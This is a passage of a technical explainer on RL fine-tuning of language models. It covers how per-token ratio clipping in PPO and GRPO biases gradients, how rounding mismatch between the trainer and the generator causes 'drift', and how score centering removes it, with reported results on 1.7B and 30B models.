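PPO and GRPO apply a separate ratio to each token, which avoids the extreme values that can come from multiplying the ratios together. The token ratios correct for the choice of each token but not for the text before it, so even without clipping they estimate the gradient of an approximate objective. With clipping, the average weighted token score depends on the prefix (the prompt and the tokens so far). A baseline with one value per prompt can't cancel averages that vary within a response.

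Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability, A always leads to a reward of 1, and B always leads to 0. The second token has no effect on the reward, so its true gradient is zero. The trained model gives two possible second tokens equal probability, but rounding errors make the generating model choose the first of them 60% of the time. Without a correction, the second token's score averages

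0.6 × 0.5(1, −1) − 0.4 × 0.5(1, −1) = 0.1(1, −1).

With leave-one-out, the average advantage is 0.5 after A and −0.5 after B. Each prefix occurs half the time, so the expected update to the second token's parameters is 0.025(1, −1) after A and −0.025(1, −1) after B. Training therefore moves the model towards the rounding error after A, the good start, and away from it after B, the bad one. Using exact token ratios would remove this effect, but clipping the ratios at 1.2 would leave a tenth of it.

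Han and Hu show that, for the group-mean and leave-one-out baselines, the extra term is the covariance between the reward and the sum of these average token scores over the response. This covariance is zero for exact ratios but generally nonzero for clipped ones.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this pull on the model "drift". The trainer keeps copying its weights to the generating software, which reintroduces the rounding error each time, so drift can build up. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model after slightly changing the weights used for generation. Training was least stable with 0/1 rewards and no baseline, and most stable with the group mean. This fits the theory, in which subtracting the mean reduces drift without eliminating it.

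Clipping is meant to keep the model from moving too far from the one that generated the responses, but it also favours tokens that are already probable. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012, before clipping applies. Some researchers thought this bias explained why models had improved even when trained on random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) derives limits on the size of the bias and concludes that it provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. Clipping does make the model's outputs less varied.

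### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin remove drift by subtracting the average score after each prefix from the token's score:

s_t − Σ_v π_gen(v) s_v,

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. In the example with prefixes A and B, this subtracts 0.1(1, −1), so the second token's expected update becomes zero. When the trainer also uses clipped ratios, it subtracts the average of the weighted scores instead.

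After this correction, any constant baseline gives the same expected update, so a fixed or greedy baseline no longer biases it. Predicting the reward exactly from each prefix would also remove drift, but would require a critic.

Storing the probability of every possible token would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most probable tokens at each step and estimate the rest from the trained model. This method performed as well as the full calculation and added less than 1% to the running time.

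They tested score centering on a 30-billion-parameter model, with a group-mean baseline throughout. They reduced the numerical precision used for generation in three stages:

- **8-bit floating point:** training was stable even without a correction and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems.
- **4-bit floating point for the stored attention values:** uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps. Score centering reached 52% and capped token ratios 51%.
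- **8-bit integers, with 4-bit integers for the stored attention values:** score centering reached 30%, capped ratios 12% and every other method less than 5%.

Old responses are a different problem because the policy has changed since they were generated. In the two-response example where p rose from 0.1 to 0.3, score centering alone gives an expected update of 0.09(1, −1), less than half the true gradient. Adding ratios capped at 2 raises it to 0.147(1, −1). Marek and Ryabinin also found that score centering worked best with capped or masked ratios when they used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and updated the generating model only every 64 steps. The clipping rules of PPO and DAPO also worked with old responses, but they failed under low precision.

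Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch severe and used short responses so that differences would appear within a few hundred steps. They expect milder mismatches to cause the same problem in longer runs, but they did not test this. Han and Hu recommend score centering, even alongside a group-mean baseline, when the trainer clips or caps token ratios. They recommend the group-mean baseline alone for whole-response ratios.
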